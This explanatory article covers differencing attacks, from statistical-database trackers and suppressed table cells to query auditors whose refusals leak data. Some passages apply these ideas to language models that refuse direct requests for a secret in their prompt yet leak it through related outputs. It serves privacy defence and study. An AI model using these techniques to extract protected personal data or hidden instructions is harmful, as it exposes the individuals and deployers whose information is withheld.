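# Information leakage through differencing across related queries

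## How can a withheld answer be recovered from other answers?

Differencing is a way to learn a fact that a question-answering system withholds, by comparing its answers to two or more related queries, none of which states the fact. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1970s, at first in statistical databases, which hold records about individuals but give out only counts, totals and averages. Other researchers studied it in logical databases, which answer yes-or-no questions and may withhold answers or give false ones to protect a secret. The problem has since arisen with language models, the programs behind chat assistants, because developers train them to refuse certain requests and the people who deploy them often put private material in their instructions.

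### A single subtraction

An employer may ask its staff's health insurer for statistics, but not for anyone's medical file. In an example from *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a draft textbook chapter on data privacy, the employer asks how many employees who joined before 10 December 2020 have lupus, an autoimmune disease. The answer is 417. It then asks about employees who joined before 11 December, and the answer is 418. The employer knows from its own files that exactly one person started work on 10 December, so it can work out that this person has lupus.

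Each answer covers more than four hundred patients, so an insurer that looked at either one alone would find nothing wrong with it. A ban on small counts would not prevent the leak. If the employer asked directly how many people who joined on 10 December have lupus, the insurer could replace the answer, 1, with "less than 5", but the rule would leave the two large counts unchanged. An insurer that published a running total of cases by joining date would release both numbers without the employer having to design the queries.

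The inference works only if the other records stay the same between the two answers. If a colleague meanwhile receives a diagnosis or leaves the company, the difference no longer reflects the newcomer alone. The employer also has to know how many people joined that day. If five people joined, the employer could infer from a difference of one only that each has a one-in-five chance of having the diagnosis, while a difference of five would reveal that all of them have it.

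### System, policy, adversary, responses

In every case of differencing, a system holds information, and a policy specifies which part of it the system must protect. An adversary is anyone who tries to infer the protected part. The adversary chooses the queries and reasons from all the responses together, along with outside knowledge.

Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, leave it to the database administrator to set the policy on what counts as confidential. Such a policy can be quite exact. For example, Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, describe a US Census Bureau rule that classed an economic total as sensitive if *n* or fewer respondents contributed more than *k* per cent of it. The bureau usually kept *n* and *k* secret.

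The adversary in this literature is an authorised user who asks permitted questions. Encryption gives no protection against such a user, as Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, because the leak comes from the database working correctly. The adversary relies heavily on outside knowledge, which can be very ordinary. Denning and Schlorer note that a salary total for two people is unsafe, since either of them can subtract their own pay to find the other's.

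A system has four ways to respond to a query, and comparison threatens all of them:

- It can give the exact answer, and the adversary subtracts one answer from another, as the employer did.
- It can give a blurred answer, one made less exact on purpose by rounding, added noise, a range or hedged wording; if the errors vary at random from one response to the next, an adversary who repeats the query can average them away.
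- It can refuse, that is, withhold the answer, and the adversary may then compute the missing value from neighbouring queries, for instance by padding the forbidden query with extra records and subtracting them afterwards (the padding condition is a tracker).
- It can give a false answer, which a later true one may contradict.

As an example of the last case, suppose the insurer protects the newcomer by reporting 417 for both dates, and then truthfully reports 418 for everyone who joined before 12 December. If the employer knows that nobody joined on the 11th, it can tell that at least one answer was false and can probably guess which.

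### What counts as disclosure

Disclosure means that the adversary learns a protected value or becomes much more confident of it. Adam and Wortmann call the disclosure exact when the adversary can infer the value itself, and partial when the adversary gets only a better estimate. For a numerical value such as income, partial disclosure occurs once the variance of the adversary's estimate, a measure of its likely spread, falls below a limit that the administrator sets.

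*What is Aggregate?* gives an example, modelled on census tables, of how a few statistics can sharply narrow the possibilities. A table for one city block reports three men with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 34. If ages run from 0 to 122, there are 317,750 possible combinations. The median cuts these to 2,883, and the mean cuts them to 31. A reader then knows that one man is 30 and that the other two ages form one of 31 pairs, though the table doesn't name the men.

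In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) distinguish between positive and negative disclosure. In their sample database of political contributions by a university's staff, learning that Baker contributed $100 is a positive disclosure, while learning only that Baker did not contribute $200 is a negative one.

A negative disclosure reveals more when it leaves fewer values possible. Ruling out $200 leaves every other amount possible, but ruling out one value of a yes-or-no property reveals the other. If the insurer had answered 417 both times, the employer would have learned that the newcomer does not have lupus. Adam and Wortmann nonetheless classify that outcome as partial disclosure. Their convention fits a policy that treats only "yes" as sensitive, which is reasonable for most diseases. It would fit vaccination records poorly, because a person may want to keep a "no" private.

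### Measuring a change of belief

When responses only partly disclose a withheld answer, Bayes' rule can express how much the adversary has learned. It combines the adversary's belief before a response with the probability of that response under each possibility to give the belief the adversary should hold afterwards.

Suppose the employer has the exact count of 417 for the earlier date, and the insurer adds random error to the later count. The insurer reports the true number with probability 60%, a number one too high with probability 20%, and a number one too low with probability 20%. Before asking, the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the newcomer has lupus, a figure far too high for the real disease but chosen to simplify the arithmetic. The insurer reports 418.

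Imagine 1,000 newcomers in this position. One hundred have lupus, so the true count is 418, and for 60 of them the insurer reports 418. Nine hundred do not, so the true count is 417, but for 180 of them the noise turns it into 418. Of the 240 who produce the report, 60 are ill:

P(ill, given a report of 418) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

The employer's belief that the newcomer is ill has risen from 10% to only 25%, but each report of 418 triples the odds because it is three times as probable if the newcomer is ill as if not. If the employer repeats the query, and the insurer adds fresh noise and reports 418 again, the belief rises to 50%. A third such report raises it to 75% and a fourth to 90%. A single report of 419 would prove that the newcomer is ill, since noise of at most one cannot turn 417 into 419. A response that is equally probable whether or not the newcomer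 is ill leaves the employer's belief unchanged.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply this idea to language models and reduce the two beliefs to one score. If *p* is the adversary's belief in the correct answer before the exchange and *p′* the belief after it, then

leakage = *p′* × log(*p′* / *p*)

With the logarithm alone, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would score the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final belief makes the first rise count a hundred times as much as the second. Using natural logarithms, if the newcomer does have lupus, the first report of 418 scores about 0.23 and the four together score about 1.98.

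However, a changed belief is not always a breach of privacy. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that anything one can learn about a person from a statistical database should be learnable without it. Dwork objects that no useful database could meet this standard. Someone who believed that everybody has two left feet would learn from a database that almost everybody has one left and one right. They would revise their belief about every person in it, but nobody's privacy would suffer. In Dwork's harder case, height is sensitive and an adversary already knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals Turing's height, even if Turing has no record in the database. A leakage score therefore needs a policy that defines which changes of belief matter and which are what the system is for.

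### Stating a secret and implying it

A secret can leak through an answer that states it, a set of answers that together imply it, or a refusal that implies it. Only the first is visible in the text of a single response. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing privacy tests for language models rely on judges that look for the secret word for word, in paraphrase or by direct implication. Such a judge would pass both of the insurer's counts, because only the difference between them reveals the secret.

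A withheld answer can also be inferred without arithmetic. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes several language-model assistants that each hold one harmless table. One table links customer numbers to names, another links them to purchases, and a third covers insurance claims. An adversary who questions the assistants in turn can infer that John, who bought a blood pressure monitor and has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one. This inference is weaker than the lupus subtraction. It makes the conclusion more likely but not certain, since John may have bought the monitor for a relative. A policy on health information would presumably still cover it.

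A refusal can reveal the withheld answer if the decision to refuse depends on that answer. Suppose an employer asks an insurer whether an employee is ill, and the insurer answers "no" if the employee is healthy but refuses to answer if the employee is ill. The employer can then infer from any refusal that the employee is ill. If the insurer instead refuses all queries about named individuals, its refusals don't reveal who is ill. The wording of the refusal may be the same under both policies, so the employer can't tell from the wording alone whether a refusal reveals the answer.

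### Databases and language models

A database and a language model look alike to an adversary, who sees only the queries and the responses. Glukhov and colleagues define a language model as a map from an input text to a probability distribution over output texts. Each response is one draw from that distribution. Fairoze and colleagues add a hidden context, such as a user's stored health or financial details, and describe the inference as a game. A challenger picks a model and a context. The adversary sends a fixed number of prompts, reads one response to each, and guesses whether some yes-or-no statement about the context is true. The employer plays the same game in two rounds, with the insurer's records as the context and the two lupus queries as the prompts. A database that gives exact answers is the special case in which one response has probability 1. Fairoze and colleagues found that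 models which refused every direct request for a secret number still leaked information about it through ordinary outputs.

The comparison between databases and language models is weaker when it comes to records. A database has a fixed list of records, so its administrator can tell exactly which people a count covers and, at least in principle, which values can be deduced from a set of counts. A language model stores what it learned in training as numerical parameters, with no row for each fact, so its developer has no comparable list to check a new answer against. The model's answers may also be wrong, and subtracting one wrong answer from another gives an unreliable result. The closest thing to a database field is a value that someone has put in the model's prompt.

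A language model may also respond differently when given the same request again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, under different settings for the randomness of their output. A separate model labelled the responses as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 attempts. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, 5% to 12% did, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because of inconsistent labelling. These rates may not hold for larger models, but they are high enough that a single refusal of one prompt and a single answer to a related one prove little. An investigator has to compare how often the model refuses or answers each prompt over many samples.

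There is often no exact policy for what a language model should withhold. A database administrator can name a column, but a developer who wants a model to withhold "harmful" information has named a category with disputed edges. In Larsen's tests, the models behaved least consistently where those edges were least clear. For requests about copyrighted text, the most common of the three labels covered on average only 57% of the responses to a request. For requests about self-harm it covered 99%, though there were only 15 such requests. Researchers who want to measure leakage avoid this problem by choosing a definite secret. Fairoze and colleagues use a random number of known length, with a prompt instructing the model to keep it private. Glukhov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions with one correct option, so that they can measure the adversary's belief in that option before and after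 the exchange.

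## Why does refusing questions about small groups fail?

Many designers and users of early statistical databases believed that individual records would stay confidential as long as the system refused queries about very small groups. They had reason to want such a rule because in 1970 Hoffman and Miller had published a simple method for learning facts about one person from counts alone, by asking how many records matched several characteristics at once. Denning and colleagues, who report both the belief and the method, examined the rule on an invented table of 12 employees in a university's College of Mathematical Sciences.

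| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($000) | Political contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
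| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

If a system answers queries about groups of any size, an adversary who knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor can ask how many such people there are. The answer is 1. The adversary then asks how many of them earn $15,000, and another answer of 1 reveals that Dodd earns that amount. A system that refuses every query matching fewer than *k* records blocks both queries if *k* is at least 2.

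The system also needs an upper limit, because a very large group is everyone in the database except a very small group. The 12 salaries add up to $194,000. The salaries of the 11 people who are not female computer science professors add up to $179,000, and the difference is Dodd's $15,000. The system therefore answers a query only if its query set holds between *k* and *n* − *k* records, where *n* is the number of records in the database. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 2, it answers for groups of 2 to 10 people. If *k* were more than half of *n*, it would answer nothing.

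### Padding the forbidden query

In 1975 Schlorer showed how to get around this rule. An adversary who may not ask about Dodd alone can ask about all the women, and then about the women who are not computer science professors. Both groups have a permitted size. The counts are 5 and 4, which confirms that only one person fits Dodd's description. The salary totals are $90,000 and $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

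The condition "female and not a computer science professor" is a tracker. Denning and colleagues call it an individual tracker, because it works for one person only. To build one, the adversary splits a description C that fits a single person into two parts, A and B, and takes T to be "A and not B". Every record that matches A matches either C or T and never both, so

q(C) = q(A) − q(T)

where q stands for a count or a total over the matching records.

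Schlorer's own version used only counts, so the adversary had to guess. To test a salary of $25,000, the adversary counts the women who are not computer science professors or who earn $25,000. The count is four, the same as without the salary condition, so Dodd does not earn that amount. With $15,000, the count rises to five, so Dodd earns $15,000. Palme's method uses totals instead of counts, so the adversary can find the salary with one subtraction instead of guessing.

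The method can fail if the description fits more than one person. Someone who knew only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department would find two records, hers and Irons's. They could use the same arithmetic to learn that one of the two earns $15,000, but not which one. If the description fits only one person but the groups A and T are too small, the adversary can add the same unrelated records to both, and these cancel in the subtraction.

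Finding a workable split takes some trial and error, but not much. In a medical database that Schlorer studied, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Ten characteristics have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so an adversary who knew all ten for a patient could find a tracker within about a thousand queries.

### One tracker for the whole database

The adversary needs a new individual tracker for each target. Denning and colleagues avoided this with the general tracker, a single condition that works for every forbidden query. A condition qualifies if it matches between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records. For the 12 employees, with *k* = 2, the range is 4 to 8 records, so "male", which matches 7, qualifies.

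The adversary starts by finding Q, the total for the whole database. The system refuses a direct query about all 12 people, but it will give the men's salaries ($104,000) and the women's ($90,000), and these add up to $194,000. Then the adversary asks about the target twice, once padded with everyone in T and once padded with everyone outside T:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

The condition "female computer science professor, or male" matches Dodd and the seven men, who together earn $119,000. The condition "female computer science professor, or female" matches the five women, who earn $90,000. Adding these two totals and subtracting the $194,000 that all twelve people earn gives Dodd's salary, $15,000.

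The formula works for any C because the two padded queries together include every record once and the members of C one extra time. A record outside C is either in T or not in T, so exactly one of the queries includes it, while both include a record inside C. Subtracting Q removes every record once, which leaves the members of C.

The system will answer both padded queries. T alone has at least 2*k* records, so adding C cannot make the group too small. T has at most *n* − 2*k* records and C, the forbidden group, has fewer than *k*, so together they have fewer than *n* − *k*. The same reasoning applies to "not T", because if T has between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records, so does "not T".

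If the system refuses C because it is too large, the adversary applies the formula to the people outside C and subtracts the result from Q. For example, the system will not total the political contributions of the eleven employees who are men or professors. The only employee outside that group is Irons, a female student. The men and Irons together gave $695, the women gave $510, and everyone gave $1,195. The first two totals both include Irons, so their sum exceeds the third by her contribution, $10. The other eleven therefore gave $1,185.

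### Can a stricter limit rule trackers out?

A general tracker can exist only if *k* is at most a quarter of *n*. Denning and colleagues prove that, within that range, one always exists if the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. For *k* = 2 that is five classes, and the employees' seven different salaries are more than enough. With fewer classes there may be no general tracker. For example, if eight records fall into classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, every query set has at most three records or at least five, but a general tracker for *k* = 2 would need exactly four.

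The paper concludes that almost all databases have a general tracker, based on a probability model in which each record is equally likely to fall into any class. In that model, the chance that a database has no tracker is already below 1% with nine records. Real records cluster, so this figure may not apply to real databases. The broader conclusion seems safer, because a database in which few people could be told apart would also be of little use to a statistician.

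Denning and colleagues concede that nobody had definitively studied how hard trackers are to find in real databases. But they cite a calculation by Schlorer that, if the values of each characteristic are equally common, often more than 99% of possible query sets are trackers. An adversary could then find one by guessing.

Raising *k* above a quarter of *n* rules out the general tracker but not the double tracker, a pair of conditions T and U in which every record that matches T also matches U. T must match between *k* and *n* − 2*k* records, and U between 2*k* and *n* − *k*. Such pairs can exist as long as *k* is at most a third of *n*.

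Suppose the system sets *k* = 4, so that it answers only for groups of 4 to 8 of the 12 employees. "Mathematics department" matches four people and "professor" matches eight, including all four mathematicians, so the pair qualifies. To find Dodd's political contribution, the adversary makes two comparisons and adds the results:

- The mathematicians plus Dodd gave $950, and the mathematicians alone gave $900. The difference of $50 is what the target gave if she is outside the mathematics department.
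- The professors gave $1,150. The professors without any mathematician who fits Dodd's description also gave $1,150, because there is no such mathematician. The difference would be the target's contribution if she were in the mathematics department, and here it is zero.

The sum, $50, is Dodd's contribution. The adversary needs at most seven distinct queries for any target, and doesn't have to know in advance whether the target belongs to T.

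Raising *k* above a third of *n* would spoil the database for statistics, because the system would answer for fewer than a third of the possible group sizes, and the records would still not be secure. Denning and colleagues found that padding often still works for particular targets when no single tracker works for everyone, and that individual trackers usually exist even when *k* is close to half of *n*.

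They do not find restricting the language of queries promising either. If the system refused queries containing "or", an adversary could still count the people who are women or professors by adding the women (5) to the professors (8) and subtracting the female professors (4). Friedman and Hoffman proposed instead that the system check the size of every group whose figures a query would help to reveal. Denning and Schlorer point out that if users may combine conditions freely, the system has to examine every combination of the characteristics named in a query, and refuse them all if any one is too rare. In the table of employees, Dodd's record alone would block every query that mentions sex, department and position together.

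### Hidden cells in published tables

A statistical office that prints tables receives no queries to refuse, but it can leave sensitive cells blank. Readers can often fill the gaps by subtraction. Denning and Schlorer illustrate this with counts of 165 people, classified by one characteristic with four values and another with five:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
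| a1 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| a2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 23 | 40 |
| a3 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 27 | 4 | 64 |
| a4 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 35 |
| Total | 28 | 25 | 41 | 38 | 33 | 165 |

Only one person has both a2 and b4. If the office blanks only that cell, a reader can add up the rest of the column (7 + 27 + 3 = 37) and subtract the result from the column total of 38. The reader may learn little from the count of 1, since anyone who can place a particular person in that cell already knows both characteristics. A companion table of salary totals with the same layout is a greater danger, because the same subtraction would reveal that person's salary.

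Blanking another cell in column b4 would not be enough, because a reader can also get the missing value from row a2 by subtracting the sum of its other cells, 39, from its total, 40. Every row and column with a gap needs at least one more gap, so the office has to blank at least four cells, at the corners of a rectangle. Statisticians call the extra gaps complementary suppressions. To hide the 1 in row a2, for example, the office could also blank the 8 in that row and the 17 and the 3 in row a4, which are all harmless counts. A reader can then work out that the two gaps in column b4 add up to 4, but the protected cell could hold any number from 0 to 4.

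The choice of rectangle affects how much a reader can infer. If the office used column b2 instead of b3, it would blank the 2 and the 1 in row a2, and the 0 and the 3 in row a4. The totals would then limit the protected cell to between 1 and 3, so a reader would know that somebody is in it. An office therefore has to check whether the published figures give the exact value and also how narrow a range they leave.

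The loss grows with the detail of the table. Denning and Schlorer note that the gaps come in blocks of 2^*m* cells in a table with *m* characteristics, or eight cells for three characteristics and sixteen for four. Working out a good pattern takes too much computation to repeat for each query, and the pattern can go out of date as the database changes, so offices plan it before publication. They can also merge categories. Combining columns b4 and b5 would replace the 1 in row a2 with a count of 24, but it would remove detail from every row and make the table less comparable with tables that keep the columns separate.

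### Areas that nearly coincide

Detail about location makes people easier to identify. According to an account that Adam and Wortmann quote, the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association a list of 188 Illinois doctors in 1963. The list broke the doctors down into more than two dozen categories, and then by medical specialty and area of residence, which made the groups so small that a reader could identify individuals without subtracting anything. A minimum group size might have prevented that disclosure, but it does not prevent geographic differencing, in which someone subtracts the figures for one area from those for a slightly larger one.

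The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Protecting Privacy for Geospatially Enabled Statistics* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which school catchment zones and the bureau's own statistical areas follow the same suburb boundaries except in a few places. If an agency published the same statistics for both, a reader could work out figures for the small pieces of land between the two sets of boundaries, where very few people might live.

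*Confidentiality of spatial data*, a chapter by Buron and Fontaine from the French statistical office Insee, illustrates several such cases under a rule that no figure may concern fewer than 10 people. In the simplest, one area lies inside another. If the outer area had 250 residents and the inner one 243, subtraction would give statistics about seven people. A reader can also add the figures for two neighbouring areas on one map and subtract the figure for an area on the other map that straddles them. Like the Australian example, these cases illustrate the risk and are not actual breaches. The US Census Bureau has examined two real maps, of its census tracts and its tabulation areas for postal ZIP codes, in *The Impact of Multiple Geographies and Geographic Detail on Disclosure Risk*.

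The risk is much easier to manage when each small area lies wholly inside one larger area. An office can then treat areas much like the cells and totals of a table. The Australian Bureau of Statistics advises that if one sub-region needs suppressing, the office must suppress at least one other in the same region. This also restricts later releases, because a new region that contained only one of the two suppressed sub-regions could expose it. The office may instead merge the sensitive sub-region with a neighbour. Buron and Fontaine add that a lake or a motorway cannot serve as the second suppressed sub-region, because readers know that nobody lives there.

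When areas do not nest, an office has to look for every combination of sums and differences that isolates a small group. Costemalle (2019), in *Detecting geographical differencing problems in the context of spatial data dissemination*, distinguishes primary secrecy, which concerns what a reader can see directly, from secondary secrecy, which concerns what a reader can deduce by recombining everything published. According to Buron and Fontaine, checking secondary secrecy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of areas grows. An office that publishes the same figures every year must also compare each release with earlier ones. Young, in *Methods of Geographical Perturbation for Disclosure Control*, warns that the problem also arises if census users are allowed to define their own small areas.

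Statistical agencies are still revising their guidance. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, published its *Guidelines for statistical disclosure control methods applied on geo-referenced data* (2025), which cover geographical differencing in depth, according to a co-author's summary, *Now online* (2024). In the United States, the Department of Commerce order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, requires the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) and to suppress figures only as a last resort. It also bars them from adding random noise to any statistical product, although the Census Bureau had done so after the 2020 Census, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

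The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) predicts that the restrictions will affect small and rural communities most, because agencies will have to withhold or merge those communities' figures. Merging two small areas in one release protects them only as long as no other release lets a reader separate their figures.

### Limiting the overlap between queries

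A statistical office can compare its tables before publishing them. A system that answers queries as they arrive can compare each new query set only with earlier ones. Trackers depend on query sets that share most of their records, so a system could refuse any query that overlaps too much with one it has already answered.

*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) analyzes how much protection this gives when every query asks for the total over exactly *k* records. If there is no limit on overlap between queries, an adversary who knows one salary, perhaps their own, needs only two queries. The adversary asks for the total of that salary and *k* − 1 others, then replaces the known record with the target's and asks again. The other salaries cancel, so the change in the total is the difference between the target's salary and the known one.

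Now suppose that no two queries may share more than *r* records, and that the adversary already knows *l* of the values. To isolate one value, the adversary must cancel every other unknown value, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. Of the *k* records in the initial query, at most *l* are already known and one may be the target. The other *k* − *l* − 1 must each appear again, and each later query can repeat at most *r* of them. The adversary therefore needs at least

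1 + (*k* − *l* − 1) / *r*

queries. With *k* = 100, *r* = 1 and no prior knowledge, that is 100 queries. Dobkin and colleagues also give a procedure that succeeds with 199, provided the database has at least 9,901 records. If it has fewer than 5,050, no sequence of permitted queries can reveal a value exactly. The limit can thus give real protection when query sets are large, overlaps are tiny and the database is fairly small. If the system allows an overlap of 50 instead of 1, however, the minimum falls from 100 queries to three. Adam and Wortmann judge that for typical settings the required number of queries is no practical obstacle.

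A strict limit also leaves honest users very little to ask. Suppose the system in the university example allows an overlap of one record and has reported the total salaries of the men and of the women. Any other group of three or more people must include at least two men or two women, so the system has to refuse it. That rules out the totals for each of the three departments and for the professors. The system could still report the total for the students, but only because they are one man and one woman.

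Denning and Schlorer dismiss overlap control as of no practical interest because most studies compare a group with some part of it. Under overlap control, a hospital could not release figures both for all its patients and for those receiving a particular treatment. Adam and Wortmann add that the system would have to store each user's past queries and compare every new one with all of them, and that several users could still defeat it by dividing the queries among themselves.

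Comparing queries in pairs can also miss what a larger set of answers reveals together. Dobkin and colleagues describe nine political donors, grouped into threes by industry, by party leaning, by the favour the administration shows them and by region. The database gives only the 12 group totals, and no two groups share more than two donors, but solving the totals as a set of equations gives every donor's contribution, including $60,000 from the first. Medians can also leak individual values. If all the values in a database differ, an adversary who may ask for the median of any nine records can determine one value exactly with at most 17 queries. To catch such combinations, a system needs an auditor that checks each new query against all previous answers.

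## When does a refusal give the answer away?

An auditor logs the queries that the system has answered and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would disclose a protected value. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) defines auditing more broadly, as examining past actions to check whether they complied with official policies. This includes checking a log afterwards to find out whether a leak has occurred. Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* calls this offline auditing and the query-by-query kind online auditing. Only an online auditor can prevent a leak, but an adversary can reason from its refusals as well as from the answers.

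### Testing sums with linear algebra

Take three employees from the university table: Adams, who earns $20,000, Baker, who earns $15,000, and Cook, who earns $25,000. An adversary asks for the total salary of each pair, in thousands of dollars:

- Adams + Baker = 35
- Baker + Cook = 40
- Adams + Cook = 45

Any two of these queries share only one person, so a rule limiting overlap to one record would permit all three. But adding the first and last totals and subtracting the middle one gives 40, which is twice Adams's salary.

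An auditor can find such combinations without trial and error. It writes each query as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every person whom the query includes. The three queries become (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). A person's unit vector is the row with a 1 in that person's place and zeros everywhere else, so Adams's is (1, 0, 0). If the values could be any numbers, the answers disclose a person's value exactly when someone can produce that person's unit vector by multiplying the rows by suitable numbers and adding them up. Here

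(1, 0, 0) = ½ × (1, 1, 0) − ½ × (0, 1, 1) + ½ × (1, 0, 1)

and the same multipliers applied to the answers give Adams's salary: 17.5 − 20 + 22.5 = 20.

The first two queries are safe to answer together. Multiplying their rows by *a* and *b* and adding them gives (*a*, *a* + *b*, *b*), and no choice of *a* and *b* turns this into a single 1 and two zeros. If Adams and Cook each earned $1,000 more and Baker earned $1,000 less, both totals would stay the same, so the totals don't reveal anyone's salary. The auditor therefore answers the first two queries and refuses the third.

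Deng (2010), in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, credits the test to Chin and Ozsoyoglu and describes Audit Expert, a system that applies it. Audit Expert reduces the rows to a standard form by Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook procedure for solving simultaneous equations. If the answers disclose a person's value, that person's unit vector appears among the reduced rows. Repeating the elimination from scratch for *m* queries over *n* records takes time proportional to *m*²*n*, so Audit Expert keeps the reduced rows and updates them in about *n*² steps for each new query. That is roughly 100 million steps for 10,000 records, which a computer can manage, but 100 trillion for ten million records.

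The test allows many more queries than an overlap limit does. After the system had given the university's salary totals for men and for women, a one-record overlap limit blocked the totals for the three departments and for professors. The auditor can give all six totals, because no combination of them isolates one person's salary. It would still refuse the total for women who are not computer science professors, which exposed Dodd's salary earlier.

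### Yes-or-no data

The linear-algebra test can miss a disclosure when only a few values are possible. In an example from Shmatikov's lecture, recast here as medical data, patients W, X, Y and Z each have a disease (1) or do not (0), and the system has given three counts:

- W + X + Y = 1
- Y + Z = 1
- X + Z = 1

If any numbers were allowed, these equations would have many solutions, such as zero for W and one half for each of the others, so the test would find nothing wrong. But if Z were healthy, X and Y would both have to be ill, and the first count would be at least 2. So Z is ill, X and Y are healthy, and W is ill.

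To catch this, the auditor must check whether any patient has the same value in every assignment of zeros and ones that fits the counts. There are 2^*n* assignments for *n* patients. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, whose work Shmatikov summarises, proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is always quick. The same is true of the search for risky combinations of map areas.

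They also found a cautious shortcut. Suppose every ill patient has a healthy partner, and every query includes either both partners or neither. Swapping the partners' values would leave all the counts unchanged, so the counts cannot reveal who is ill. If an auditor answers only when it can pair everyone this way, its answers will not reveal who is ill, but it will refuse some harmless queries.

With yes-or-no data, a count for two patients discloses neither diagnosis if the answer is 1, but both if it is 0 or 2. Everyone in any group might be ill, so an auditor that refuses whenever a possible answer would disclose a value must refuse every count. Shmatikov notes that this seems to be a reason for the auditor to check the true values and refuse only when the true answer would disclose a value. Such an auditor answers more queries, but its refusals depend on the data.

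### Three numbers that add up to 15

In *Denials leak information* (2013), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that refusals of this kind can disclose the values the auditor is protecting. They first presented this result in 2005. In the standard example, which Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a database holds three numbers. The adversary asks for their sum and gets 15. It then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses.

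If the adversary knows that the auditor refuses only when the true answer would disclose a value, it can reason as follows:

1. The largest number is at least 5, because three numbers below 5 cannot add up to 15.
2. If the largest number were above 5, the answer would not disclose any of the three. An answer of 6, for example, would fit 6, 5 and 4 in any order, as well as 6, 6 and 3. The auditor would therefore have answered.
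3. The auditor refused, so the largest number is exactly 5.
4. Three numbers that add up to 15, with none above 5, must all be 5.

Answering "5" at this point would have disclosed the same three values as refusing did. The flaw was in the auditor's rule, which called for a refusal only in this case.

Queries for maxima alone can cause the same problem. In another of Deng's examples, the adversary knows that the largest of four values is 10, and the auditor refuses to give the largest of the first three. An answer of 10 would have been harmless, because any of the three could be the 10. The true answer must therefore be lower, so the fourth value is 10. If the auditor does answer 10, the adversary can ask for the larger of the first two values, and a refusal shows that the third is 10.

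An adversary could apply this to a whole database. Suppose it holds the salaries of 1,000 people, no two the same, and the adversary divides the people at random into 250 groups of four. In each group, there is a one-in-two chance that the third or fourth person earns the most, in which case a refusal discloses that person's exact salary. The adversary would learn about 125 salaries with fewer than 700 queries. Kenthapadi's *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* likewise reports that an attacker could use some of the earlier auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in a database.

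An auditor that ignores its own earlier refusals leaks still more. In a simplified version of another example from Shmatikov's lecture, three values lie between 0 and 100, and the policy forbids narrowing any of them down to a range one unit wide. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two values. Any sum between 1 and 199 would have left each value a wider range than that, so the adversary learns that both values are at most 1 or both are at least 99. The adversary then asks for the sum of the second and third values. The auditor checks new queries only against its earlier answers, and it has given none, so it answers 50. The second value therefore cannot be 99 or more, so the first two values lie between 0 and 1, and the third lies between 49 and 50.

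### Refusals that the adversary can predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is to decide whether to refuse without using undisclosed data. They call an auditor simulatable if someone who has only the past queries, their answers and the new query could work out whether the auditor will refuse. Shmatikov's lecture describes a simulator, a program that makes the same decisions as the auditor without access to the database.

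An adversary has everything that the simulator needs. It can run the simulator before it sends the query, so the real refusal adds nothing to what it already knew. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Let D be any data set that fits the answers so far. Then

P(D | answers, refusal) = P(D | answers) × P(refusal | D, answers) / P(refusal | answers)

A simulatable auditor is equally likely to refuse whichever of these data sets is the real one, so the two probabilities of refusal cancel, and the adversary's belief in D is the same after the refusal as before it. Since this holds at every step, one could delete all the refusals from the exchange without losing any information about the data. The argument extends beyond statistical databases to logical ones, and an investigator can ask whether a language model would have refused just as often if the secret had been different.

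But simulatability alone does not make the answers safe, because an auditor that answered every query would also be simulatable. The auditor must also refuse a query whenever answering it would lead to a disclosure for at least one data set that fits the past answers.

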